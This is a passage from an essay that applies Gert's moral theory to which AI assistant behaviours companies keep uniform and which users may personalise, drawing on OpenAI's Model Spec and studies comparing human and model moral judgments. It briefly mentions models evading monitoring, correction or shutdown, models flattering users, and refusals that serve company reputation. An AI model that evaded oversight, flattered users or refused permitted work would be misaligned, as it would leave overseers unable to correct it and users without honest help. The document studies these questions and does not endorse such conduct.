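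Gert's third question concerns the beliefs and desires of the person harmed, whereas a setting records what the searcher wants. Leo's desires are the same whoever searches for him. Anyone who favours a dossier when a friend requests it about a stranger must also favour it when a stranger requests it about a friend. Many people who would turn on the permissive setting would fail this test, because they would not want strangers to have the same information about them.

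A user may sincerely believe that everybody, including her, would be better off if addresses and routines were easy to find, and she could be one of the judges in the third row of the table who would allow the step. But she would be accepting the risk on Leo's behalf as well as her own, and he has not agreed. If the company decides to disclose people's employers and social media accounts, it should do so under a public rule that protects everyone equally.

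A uniform rule can still take account of facts about the person asking. Gert's ten questions cover special duties and emergencies. A police officer looking for a missing man is performing a different kind of act from Victor, even if both want the same address. But anyone can say they are a police officer, so the assistant should not change its answer because of an unsupported claim. An operator that serves police forces can check who its users are, then give wider access to all who have the same duty.

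## Where do AI companies and researchers draw the line today?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, version of 27 October), a public document on how the company's models should behave, forbids them to give out private information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. No user or operator can change that, so the models should not give Nina her date's home address, whatever settings she or a dating app built on them chooses. Gert's premises led to much the same rule for home addresses and daily routines.

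OpenAI drew its line by asking who should have the authority to change each rule. Researchers who write about personalisation more often ask whom a behaviour affects. Both questions often lead to the same line as Gert's, though sometimes for reasons that have little to do with moral agreement.

### Whom does the behaviour affect?

In a 2026 paper arguing for personalised models, Gârbacea objects to how companies usually train models. People compare pairs of answers, and the company trains one model to give the answers they prefer on average. If 60 percent of those people like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, the model becomes direct with everyone. Gert thought voting was a good way to choose among acceptable options, but he had in mind decisions such as speed limits, which a society has to make together. Outvoting the 40 percent achieves nothing, because people can disagree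 about caveats without getting in each other's way.

Gârbacea sorts behaviour into three categories. Style, format and level of expertise are "clearly appropriate" to personalise. Personalisation requires safeguards when it involves value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people or emotionally charged situations. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties must remain the same for everyone, whatever users say they prefer.

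Gârbacea's test is whether a behaviour mainly affects the user. It is easier to apply than Gert's, because nobody has to imagine a panel of judges. But many behaviours affect other people without breaking a moral rule, such as choosing whom to invite to a wedding. The test therefore needs an account of which harms count and when someone is responsible for them, which Gert's rules could supply.

Gârbacea's middle category also differs from the contested zone because it depends mostly on the topic. Assisted dying is a value-laden topic, but an assistant that explains the law accurately breaks no rule. Thank-you notes are not a sensitive topic, but impartial people disagree about whether it is justified to write a false one for an ugly vase. As a safeguard, Gârbacea wants companies to show users what the system has inferred about them and let them correct or delete it. This protects users whom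 the assistant has misjudged, but not the colleague who receives the note.

Gârbacea's position on factual accuracy is close to Gert's rule against deception, with one difference. An assistant may lie to a user who has asked it to play a murder suspect, so a sensible uniform rule would only forbid it from misleading people who expect the truth.

Gârbacea also considers the worry that if every user's assistant behaves differently, nobody can audit the company or hold it to account. Gârbacea replies that an assistant can adapt its style and emphasis while keeping the same commitments on accuracy and safety. Leo has another reason to want common commitments, because he can find out what an assistant may reveal about him only if the answer doesn't depend on strangers' settings.

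Other researchers have proposed nested limits, in which governments and international bodies would set the outermost ones, companies and other organisations would set narrower ones, and users could personalise whatever remained. This helps with a question that Gert's classes leave open, which is who should settle a matter that has several acceptable answers. But it does not ensure that each layer stays within the acceptable range. For example, a government could prohibit assistants from criticising it, and users could then personalise their assistants only within a limit that no impartial person would publicly allow.

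### What OpenAI lets users change

Every rule in OpenAI's Spec has a level of authority. Root rules are the same in all products, and neither users nor operators can change them. Users and operators can't change system rules either, but OpenAI can vary those between products or between adults and children. Most other rules are defaults. Operators' instructions take priority over users', so a business can keep its homework tutor from writing love letters. OpenAI gives operators this freedom partly because it expects those with needlessly strict products to lose customers.

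OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company has two kinds of default. Defaults for tone and style can change with the context. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't have to add that it may swear. Defaults for truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks, because people need to be able to rely on them and OpenAI does not want them to "quietly drift based on vibes".

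OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the new text as a reorganisation around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. The company dropped most of its detailed style guidance so that models can follow people's preferences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the levels of authority fundamentally unchanged. Most rules remain defaults, as *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports, but OpenAI keeps firm limits where it thinks people need protection. The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, and the company admits its models do not fully match it yet.

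The line between asking for a perspective and hinting at one is close to Gert's treatment of consent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and operators may still ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer this from what they seem to want to hear. If Omar asks for the best case for a wealth tax, he knows he is getting one side. But if he asks whether a wealth tax would work, and the model guesses his politics from earlier chats and leaves out the objections, he will think he has read a balanced answer, though every sentence may be true. He has not agreed to a one-sided answer, and the model could easily have asked him whether he wanted one.

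Memory makes such guesses more common. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the current request. Gert's premises support this caution, since a user who once wanted blunt comments on a job application has not thereby asked for them on a eulogy for her father.

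OpenAI also committed in the 2025 text that, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, customisation, personalisation and localisation must never override any rule ranked above context-dependent defaults, except to comply with the law. Since users can change many of these higher-ranked rules by asking outright, the commitment seems to limit what OpenAI's own features may do on their behalf. OpenAI encourages operators to follow the same commitment but does not require it.

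A user's explicit request is a weaker justification for a response that will hurt someone else. In 2025 OpenAI treated its rule against gratuitous abuse as a default that users could switch off. In its example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to make fun of him, and it does. He has consented, and he enjoys it. But the rule covers abuse "toward individuals", so its wording does not clearly distinguish the professor from a user who wants to humiliate a short, balding colleague.

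OpenAI has a root rule against hateful content about protected groups, so the model refuses to help a user taunt a boy at school for being gay. By Gert's test, the model should also refuse to help taunt him for being short. No impartial person would want everyone to know that tormenting a child at school is allowed, whatever the reason. Other rules in the Spec may prevent the worst of this, but a user's explicit request cannot justify helping with it.

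OpenAI gives a similar case in the 2026 text. A user might on reflection regret sending an angry email, so the model can raise this and then leave the decision to the user. This respects the user's freedom, but the recipient's feelings matter too. An angry email to a landlord who has ignored a broken boiler for a month is easy to justify. But if the landlord has done nothing wrong, the user's calm decision to send it does not make it acceptable.

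### Nine requests compared

The table compares OpenAI's treatment of nine requests with the results of the four steps derived from Gert's premises. All nine requests come from the examples in the 2025 text. OpenAI does not use the four steps.

| Request | OpenAI's model in October 2025 | Result of the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| "Roast me", from the professor | Complies | Uniform permission |
| A story with explicit sex | Writes a tamer version | Free personalisation for adults |
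| The full lyrics of a song still in copyright | Refuses and offers an analysis | Uniform refusal, if copying them is illegal |
| A flatmate advert that says "no white people" | Writes it without the exclusion | Uniform refusal |
| A flatmate advert that says "no parents" | Complies | Contested |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuses and offers an untargeted letter | Uniform refusal |
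| Arguments tailored to change the user's own vote | Gives general arguments only | Uniform permission, if the user is who he says he is |
| The mayor's personal phone number | Refuses and offers the office number | Uniform refusal |
| How to grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample | Refuses | Uniform refusal |

The two flatmate adverts show how close boundaries can be even when they differ. Both adverts exclude people from an opportunity, which Gert counts as a loss of freedom. If everyone knew that people may refuse to share a flat with a child, parents would find it harder to rent a room, but people in shared flats would keep control over noise and space at home. Impartial people can weigh these effects differently. Letting each household decide is reasonable as long as parents can find rooms elsewhere, but a city with a severe housing shortage might need a common rule.

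Some judges might also defend a person's freedom to choose whom she lives with on any ground, including race. The advert is much harder to defend, because it tells every reader of one race not to apply. If everyone knew such adverts were allowed, members of an unpopular group could expect to see them all over the city. OpenAI's reason for leaving out the exclusion is simply that it would be discriminatory.

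The man who wants his mind changed is 41, has two young daughters and is thinking of voting for a certain candidate. He asks the model to test his beliefs by arguing against them. He has consented, and the exercise would probably benefit him. But OpenAI has the model avoid arguments aimed at him personally, because anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Someone could also pretend to be the woman who asks for a sexual image of herself. Honest users lose something in both cases, though the man loses less because he still gets the general case against his candidate.

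OpenAI's rule on political persuasion goes further than Gert's premises require, because it also bars help with messages for particular groups, such as 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain. In OpenAI's example, the user wants to stir up anti-government feeling by playing on that group's economic anxieties, which few judges would allow. But a candidate may also want a truthful leaflet that explains her farm policy to farmers, and it is hard to say which moral rule that breaks. OpenAI says it is being cautious because its models are becoming more persuasive. A company may decline to write the leaflet, but it cannot claim that every impartial person would condemn a rival that wrote it.

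The privacy rule has an exception. A user can upload an alumni directory and have the model turn it into a table of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI argues that the user already has the information, so converting it adds very little risk, and that many other tools could do the job. The first argument is good on Gert's premises, because it concerns how much harm the act causes. The second is the excuse that someone else would have helped, which is not enough by itself.

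OpenAI may be stricter than Gert's premises about the safety check Nina wanted. A date's conviction for violence could well count as sensitive information, which the model would then have to withhold. In the invented figures for the dossier, every judge allowed the check. But OpenAI's caution is understandable, because cases of mistaken identity could change the verdict.

### Uniform rules with other foundations

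Moral agreement helps to explain why OpenAI's models refuse to help with weapons, but the size of the possible harm explains why they refuse honest people too. If only one in ten million people who ask how to grow a dangerous pathogen would use the answer in an attack, and that attack would kill 100,000, answering everyone would cause an average of one death for every hundred questions. Very few of those people could learn anything that would justify that harm, so the judges should agree, as they did about a speed limit that caused 10,000 deaths a step.

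OpenAI lets its model answer some questions on the subject, such as whether the United States regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen, because the answer helps nobody to spread it. But the model makes no exception for "seemingly legitimate research" when it refuses restricted content. Gert's premises would let a company treat a laboratory whose identity it has checked differently, just as they would let it give police officers wider access to addresses. Only OpenAI could write that exception into a root rule, because operators cannot change one.

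If two root rules conflict, OpenAI wants the model to do nothing. That would be bad advice for a person such as the woman who finds the injured cyclist, but it is more defensible for an AI model, because an assistant that declines to help rarely breaks a moral rule. The exception is an assistant that a hospital offers as a medical adviser, because the hospital has a duty to its patients.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the ground that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Gert's premises can accommodate this without appealing to moral disagreement. Consent justifies less when the person does not fully understand what she is agreeing to, so a 14-year-old who asks for brutal comments on her appearance is in a different position from the professor. The protections should apply to every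 teenager in the same position, whatever their moral opinions.

Age also explains much of OpenAI's rule on erotica. Fictional characters can't be hurt, and an adult who reads about them having sex harms nobody. In 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to allow such stories in "age-appropriate contexts", while ruling out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Gert's premises support the same distinction. A deepfake has a victim whatever the age of the person who requests it, but a company that could reliably recognise adults would lose its main reason for refusing them erotica.

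**Law.** OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented the first version of the Spec, which required the model to comply with applicable laws, and noted that legality may depend on where the operator and the user are. Laws therefore make an assistant's behaviour uniform within a country but allow it to vary between countries. Mowshowitz finds that the Spec's 2026 text puts more emphasis on violations of law and the exposure of private information as reasons for root rules, and less on physical harm, and thinks the change is for the worse.

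OpenAI's refusals to reproduce song lyrics or get round a newspaper's paywall resemble Gert's case of illegally copying software for a friend. A user who thinks copyright law is far too strict can campaign to change it, but her opinion alone gives the assistant no reason to help her break it.

An unjust law is harder for a company to handle. If a country prohibited assistants from explaining contraception, the law would look unjustified, because contraception breaks none of Gert's rules and keeping people ignorant of it can cause them serious harm. A company there could obey, withdraw its product or break the law. Impartial people may well disagree about whether to break it, especially if the company's local staff could go to prison, but they should agree that the assistant must not tell users that contraception doesn't work. OpenAI promises more openness when local laws significantly change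 its models' behaviour, above all where human rights are at stake. If the assistant tells users that it may not discuss a subject in their country, they at least know to look elsewhere.

One of the three goals OpenAI lists for its models in its 2025 Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. An impartial judge would give OpenAI's reputation no more weight than anybody else's. A company may still refuse a harmless request because it fears bad headlines, just as a newspaper may decline a harmless advert, but the refusal is not evidence that the request was wrong. Companies could help by saying which of their uniform rules protect other people and which protect the company.

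Some limits on AI behaviour reflect doubts about the AI itself. According to KIberblick, a section on human oversight added in 2026 requires OpenAI's models to remain correctable and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. In *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. It kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases and left much other behaviour adjustable. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic wants it to generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

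This reason for uniformity does not depend on what people would publicly allow if they knew all the facts, because nobody can yet reliably check the relevant fact, which is whether a model's values are sound. If a model's values were flawed, a user who switched off its respect for oversight would expose everyone to the consequences, probably without knowing that anything was wrong.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's document, which relies on principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's, which emphasises character and virtue. Gert's system has something of both approaches, since people need judgment to apply his ten rules. Relying on rules makes a model easier to predict in the cases they cover. Relying on judgment may work better for requests that nobody foresaw, but it gives two users with the same request less assurance of getting the same answer.

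OpenAI's 2026 revision also moved one principle the other way, from a uniform rule to a default. Models used to have a root-level duty to control and report the side effects of their actions, but users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little in practice. By Gert's premises, whether users may override this duty should depend on who bears the side effects. A user may let an AI agent delete her own old files to save time, but she cannot consent to the loss of her colleagues' files.

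### "No one morally correct answer"

OpenAI's March 2026 post explained why a clever model could not work out the right behaviour from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective standard. But models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and intelligence alone does not determine how to trade off values. Gert makes a similar argument about the speed limit, in which Anna and Ben know all the same facts and still choose differently.

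But the sentence could mean either that a question has several acceptable answers or only that some people reject the correct one. People disagreed about slavery, for example, but Gert thinks it had only one acceptable answer. OpenAI can defend a public rulebook under either reading, because people need to know which rules a model follows and be able to argue about them. It does need to choose between the readings when it decides which rules users may change.

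OpenAI is reluctant to train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. It says this would mean judging morality on a very broad scale, and it prefers to give users freedom within limits. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes this as intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions.

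In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. By Gert's test, this request is probably contested. Adults who buy cigarettes know they are dangerous, but many of them started young and would like to stop, and other people breathe the smoke. Writing the plan for everyone is a defensible policy, but it sides with those who think selling cigarettes is acceptable, so it is not neutral, just as leaving abortion to individuals is not neutral. A request to make the cigarettes more addictive would be different, because Gert thought every impartial person would reject that.

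OpenAI is also stricter than Gert about silence. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI as saying that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". For Gert, an assistant that openly declines to discuss assisted dying normally breaks no rule. OpenAI's worry makes more sense for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If one friend avoids the subject, a person can ask plenty of others, but a widely used assistant that avoids it may keep a whole public from learning what the law says.

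### Whose opinions count?

Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Spec, and dozens have contributed text. The company says it was pleasantly surprised that its staff often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough. Yet agreement inside a company is weak evidence of what all impartial people would accept. The staff share an employer, most of them presumably want it to succeed, and they may share opinions that people elsewhere would dispute, just as Chester Southam's colleagues agreed with one another about his cancer cell injections.

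OpenAI has therefore asked outsiders as well. It collects comments through feedback forms and public critiques, and calls its wider efforts to gather public input "collective alignment". Maginative reports that more than 1,000 users gave feedback in a pilot study, part of OpenAI's work on measuring how well its models followed the Spec. When OpenAI published the October 2026 text, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

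Public input exercises can reveal a harm that nobody at the company had thought of, or show that people read a rule differently from the way its writers meant it. They can also help to choose among acceptable defaults. But public input, like a vote, cannot make an unacceptable answer acceptable, and a survey is a poor way to find out whether a violation is unjustified in Gert's sense. If 990 people out of 1,000 reject something, the other ten may have misunderstood the facts or may have a defence that the majority overlooked, and someone has to ask them for their reasons to find out.

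The wording of the question also matters, because "Would you like the assistant to do this for you?" invites people to think about their own convenience. A question based on Gert's test would be whether they are willing for everyone to know that the assistant will do this for anyone who makes the same request, including a request about them.

A panel of users also leaves out many of the people who bear the risk. Leo may never have used the assistant that compiles information about him, and the colleague who receives the false thank-you note may not know that an AI wrote it. Companies could recruit such people, for example by asking people who have been stalked about the rules on addresses. They know more than most users about what a stranger can do with a home address and a gym timetable. Their answers would not automatically settle the matter, though, since they might put too little weight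 on the assaults that a background check could prevent.

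## Do people and language models agree and disagree where Gert's account predicts?

If Gert is right, people should agree about most moral questions. When well-informed people still disagree, it should be because, for example, they rank harms differently or make different predictions about how others will behave. Language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so they might show the same pattern. Since 2023 researchers have tested both people and models, often with cases built on Gert's ten rules. The results broadly fit his account in clear cases. In hard cases people are divided, as he would expect, but recent models usually favour one side. None of these studies asked people what they would publicly allow, so the evidence on weak justification is indirect.

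### A survey built on Gert's rules

Nino Scherrer, Claudia Shi, Amir Feder and David Blei presented the MoralChoice survey in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. The survey has 687 clear cases and 680 hard ones. These add up to 1,367, but the paper gives the total as 1,767. In one clear case, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run them over. In one hard case, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can help or refuse.

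GPT-4 wrote the clear cases. The researchers gave it one of Gert's rules at a time and asked for situations in which anyone with common sense would keep the rule. After they removed duplicates and incoherent drafts, three paid annotators judged whether one action in each case was clearly better. The researchers kept a case if at least two annotators said yes.

For the hard cases, the researchers wrote 100 examples themselves, ten for each rule. They then had an older OpenAI model write more in the same style and told it to add a detail that made breaking the rule more attractive. They read about 2,000 drafts and kept 680.

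In the hard cases, annotators marked which of Gert's rules each action broke, but not which action was better. All three agreed on these marks about 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent in the clear cases. This fits Gert's claim that people can disagree about whether an act breaks a rule, though careless marking would produce the same pattern.

A case is therefore "hard" because the researchers found it hard. *MoralReason* (2025), which uses the hard cases to test whether training changes a model's moral decisions, reads more into the label and describes them as cases where annotators disagreed about the better action.

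Gert would not count every hard case as contested. In one, a student can either write a final paper or pay a friend to write it. If everyone knew that students were allowed to buy their papers, nobody could trust a grade, and it is hard to imagine an impartial person wanting that.

The clear cases also contain no strongly justified violations, because they all offer a choice between keeping a rule and breaking it without a good reason. The woman who misses a film to help an injured cyclist would not fit, because she is obviously right to break her promise. A model that kept every rule in all circumstances would therefore get full marks. Some of the cases also barely offer a choice. In one, a surgeon can follow the correct procedure or "make a critical mistake during the operation".

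The annotators also had to treat harm to animals as equal to harm to people. That makes marking simpler, but Gert thinks rational people disagree about whether the two are equal.

### What the models of 2023 chose

The researchers put the cases to 28 models from seven companies. Because a model's answer can depend on the question's wording, they used three wordings and presented the two actions in both orders, for six versions of each case. If they had used only one order, a model that always picked the first action would seem to have a firm preference. With both orders, it chooses each action 50 percent of the time.

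For each hard case they collected ten answers to each version and averaged the results. Suppose a model refuses to help the mother die 9, 10, 10, 8, 9 and 8 times across the six versions. That is 54 refusals in 60 answers, so its score for refusing is 90 percent.

In the clear cases, most models chose the common-sense action. The exceptions were mainly the smallest models, some of which changed their answers when the wording changed. Models also did badly in a few cases about games and sport, where at least seven of the 28 strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball, to deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck or to take a shortcut in a marathon.

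In the hard cases, most models were split close to evenly, but seven usually had a clear preference, with an average split of about 80 to 20. Four of these seven (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) also tended to take the same side. The correlation between any two of the four models' preferences was at least 0.75, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. All four strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die. They also preferred continuing a revolution that would cost some lives but could free many people, and telling a colleague that a friend had taken credit for the colleague's work.

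Scherrer and colleagues suspected that the companies had instilled these preferences by training the models on human ratings, but they could not check this.

The other models were sure about clear cases and had near-even scores on hard ones, which seems to fit Gert's account, but an even score may not mean that a model was unsure about the case. The model may have been answering more or less at random. Some models also tried to decline, and the researchers then told them not to answer that they could not decide. When a model still gave no valid answer to one version of a case, the researchers scored that version as 50 percent.

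More importantly, an unsure model differs from a group of people who disagree. Anna and Ben would set different speed limits, but both are quite sure of their opinions, and neither would answer 100 half the time and 120 the other half. And anyone who thinks both limits are acceptable can't say so in a survey that demands one answer.

### Newer models take sides

The models in that survey are now very old. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used 302 of the hard cases to test 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they queried in November 2025. They used only cases in which the annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule in question.

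Most of these models were no longer undecided. In the median case, 19 of the 22 had a less than 50 percent chance of choosing the rule-breaking action. Newer releases from most companies leaned further towards keeping the rules. The largest models usually gave nearly all their answers to one side. Letting GPT-5.1 reason step by step made little difference.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the cases. On average, 57 percent chose to break the rule. In 12 of the 20 cases the vote was fairly even, with between 30 and 70 percent choosing to break the rule. The recent GPT and Claude models came that close to an even split in at most four cases.

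The researchers then sorted each case by whether people mostly kept the rule, mostly broke it or were divided, and did the same for each model. GPT-5.1 matched people in nine of the 20 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, matched people most often, in 13 cases.

Recent models mostly take the cautious side in cases where people are split. Gert's theory partly supports this. Someone who keeps a moral rule usually needs no justification, so a model that declines to break rules in hard cases will rarely do anything unacceptable. The exceptions are cases where someone has a duty to act, as when a guard could stop a kidnapper. But the model would be mistaken if it told a user that breaking the rule in a hard case was wrong. A widely used model can also make one acceptable answer look like the only acceptable one, especially if its competitors give the same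 answer.

It is harder to say how often the newest models agree with one another. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether AI agents cooperate more when they learn that they are similar. To measure similarity, they compared the answers of five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, to several sets of questions. On 150 questions from MoralChoice, every pair of models gave the same answer at least 62 percent of the time, compared with about half for two models choosing at random. But the 150 questions mixed clear cases with hard ones, and models that agree about running over pedestrians may still disagree about assisted suicide.

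### Details that should not matter, and some that should

On Gert's account, the verdict on a violation may change only if the answer to one of his ten questions changes. A bad smell an hour earlier changes none of those answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tested whether such irrelevant details affect models anyway, using 60 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant short stories and pictures. A model might read about a picnic or a foul smell and then face a case from MoralChoice set "later".

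Unpleasant stories made the four models tested more likely to break rules. The largest effect was on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, whose average chance of keeping the rule fell by more than 30 percentage points in the *clear* cases. Pleasant stories also made that model worse, so any extra text may confuse it. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the group, was steadier, and in the hard cases unpleasant stories had no statistically significant effect on it compared with no story.

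Irrelevant circumstances may influence people too. Some psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute these experiments. If the effects are real, some of the disagreement in any survey comes from the circumstances in which people answered it.

Sauter and Schirmer studied details that could plausibly matter. In one case, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of detail added, on average, to the chance of choosing to break the rule. The people judged 20 cases and the models many more, so small differences mean little.

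| What the new version adds | People | GPT-5.1 | Average of three Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Vivid suffering | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| A family member or friend | 12 | 5 | 6 |

Gert would expect the added consequences to change some verdicts. The researchers meant to change only the emphasis, but preventing further crimes is an extra benefit, and the prevention of harm is on his list. It is less clear that he would expect the screams to change verdicts. Anyone can guess that hostages are terrified, so a judge who changes her mind on hearing the screams either failed to imagine the case properly before or is now giving the suffering too much weight.

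People's answers changed most in the family version, which comes closest to testing impartiality. This seems to count against the idea that ordinary people reason as Gert describes, because an impartial person may not excuse a killing just because it helps her own relatives. But the result could still fit his account in two ways. Parents have special duties to their children, which Gert counts as morally relevant. And a person might be willing for everyone to know that anyone may go further to save their own family than to save strangers. The survey asked people what they would do, so we don't know whether they would allow a stranger to do the same for his family.

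People and models also changed their choices in different cases. Across the 20 cases, the shifts in people's choices and in GPT-5.1's were almost uncorrelated (0.03 to 0.11 for the three kinds of addition). In cases of assisted death, for example, vivid descriptions of agony changed people's choices but not those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer think the companies' safety training is probably the reason.

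### Everyday quarrels

Most people's moral problems don't involve hostages or gang leaders. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from a popular Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 for each dilemma, and each judgment includes a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and a reason. The researchers rewrote the posts and discarded those that a model could still trace to the forum, so that models could not repeat what they had learned from it.

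They asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of people who called the action acceptable with the share of the model's answers that did. The gap averaged 25 points for the best single models, which were OpenAI's. An example would be 60 percent of people calling something acceptable and a model doing so in 85 percent of its answers. The gap was small where at least 90 percent of people agreed. It widened as agreement among people fell, to about 34 points for the OpenAI models in the most divided dilemmas. Where people split evenly, a gap that size means a model gives one of the two answers about 84 percent of the time.

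The models usually answered "acceptable" in these dilemmas, which on this forum favours the person asking, so flattery could partly explain this. Telling the models to answer as a person of a particular age and gender did not help, but pooling the answers of different models helped a little.

Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Both mentioned autonomy more than any other value, but it made up 22 percent of the models' mentions and only 5.5 percent of people's. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 82 percent of their mentions, compared with 35 percent for people's top ten. A model that nearly always uses the same few values will miss many of the ways people rank harms.

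Russo and colleagues improved the model's match with people by 64 percent. They drew values at random from the reasons people had given about similar topics and told the model to judge in light of those values. This is useful for a company that wants its model to reflect the range of public opinion, but less useful for finding out which opinions are defensible, because the range includes people who misread the post.

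The forum also can't show how much people disagree in general. Posts that split the commenters evenly were about as common in the collection as posts on which nearly all of them agreed, but people ask strangers for a verdict when they are unsure of it, so clear cases are underrepresented. Some of the disputes also fall outside Gert's three classes. One user asked about refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. Refusing breaks no moral rule unless the user had promised to pay, and Gert would call paying generous.

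People and language models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the majority verdict of human annotators in 88 or 89 percent of cases. The annotators and the models also picked the moral principles behind their verdicts, and the models' choices agreed with one another far more than with people's. For principles of duty, the overlap between people and models was only 0.235, where overlap is the number of principles both sides chose divided by the number either chose. If a person picks honesty and loyalty and a model picks honesty and fairness, the overlap is 0.33.

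A shared verdict is enough to put a violation in one of Gert's classes, but knowing the judges' reasons helps predict their verdicts on other cases. Two judges may both reject a lie, one because it hurts the listener and the other because it weakens trust. They may disagree if the listener would never find out and would be happier for the lie.

### The same act in different circumstances

Gert's theory predicts that people will judge the same act differently when its morally relevant features differ. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, tested something close to this. They took three of Gert's rules, those against killing, deceiving and breaking the law, and chose six acts that break them:

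- euthanasia
- killing to protect someone
- lying to support someone
- lying out of self-interest
- stealing
- illegal protest

They wrote 50 variants of each, and 101 people said whether they blamed the person in the story, supported them or felt neutral.

For each act, Morlat and colleagues grouped the variants that drew a similar spread of judgments from people, and had a language model list what each group's variants had in common. This system predicted the most common judgment about 60 percent of the time. Open models that answered the question directly did so about 30 percent of the time, no better than guessing among three options. People's judgments therefore depended on more than the act. But the groups come from how people voted, not from Gert's ten questions, so the result does not show that his list of features is the right one.

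All these samples are culturally narrow. About 90 percent of the MoralChoice annotators lived in the United States, and 86 percent of Sauter and Schirmer's participants had a European background. Morlat and colleagues, who ran their survey in English and French, also point to the Moral Machine experiment (2018), an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, which found large differences between countries. These differences fit Gert's account if they come from different rankings of harms. If people in some countries also accepted violations that he thinks no impartial person could accept, he would have to show that they had their facts wrong or were making exceptions for themselves.

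### What a split vote can show

A split vote does not prove that a violation is weakly justified. In one of the stories Morlat and colleagues used, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Of the people who judged it, 59 percent supported the farmer, 24 percent were neutral and 18 percent blamed him. The printed story doesn't include whether the stranger was armed, yet the language model listed "armed attacker" among its features. Human readers may also have made different assumptions about the stranger. If so, some of them were judging self-defence and others were judging the killing of a lost hiker, and the disagreement might disappear once they learned what had happened.

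Annotators may also be partial, tired or in a hurry. Sauter and Schirmer asked people to go with their gut feeling, which is a sensible way to learn about intuitions, but the second step of Gert's procedure takes some thought.

A unanimous vote is weak evidence that all informed, impartial and rational people would agree, especially when the panel is small. Suppose one such person in five would allow a violation, so that it is weakly justified. Three chosen at random would all reject it 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). At least two would reject it 90 percent of the time, which is enough for it to count as clear under MoralChoice's majority rule.

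Larger panels are more likely to include someone from a small minority. If a share *q* of qualified people would allow a violation, the chance that a panel of *n* people contains none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A panel of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one person from a minority of 5 percent. For a minority of 1 percent, the same chance requires a panel of about 300. But somebody in a panel of 300 will probably misread the question, so researchers would still have to ask any dissenters for their reasons.

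A 95 to 5 vote indicates weak justification just as a 50 to 50 vote does, if the minority is informed, impartial and rational. Researchers who treat the most even votes as the most contested cases are measuring how common each opinion is, not whether a violation is weakly justified.

### A better test

A study could get closer to Gert's question by improving the conditions in which people disagree and seeing which disagreements remain. Nobody seems to have run one like this on his rules. It might go as follows:

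1. **Fix the facts.** Each case answers Gert's ten questions explicitly, so that everybody judges the same act. The set includes violations that everyone should allow, such as the broken cinema promise, and pairs of cases that differ in one answer only.
2. **Take a first vote, then inform people.** Participants can ask for missing facts, and all of them see the same evidence.
3. **Ask what they would publicly allow.** Participants answer once about strangers and again with themselves or a friend as the victim, and anyone whose answer changes has to reconsider.
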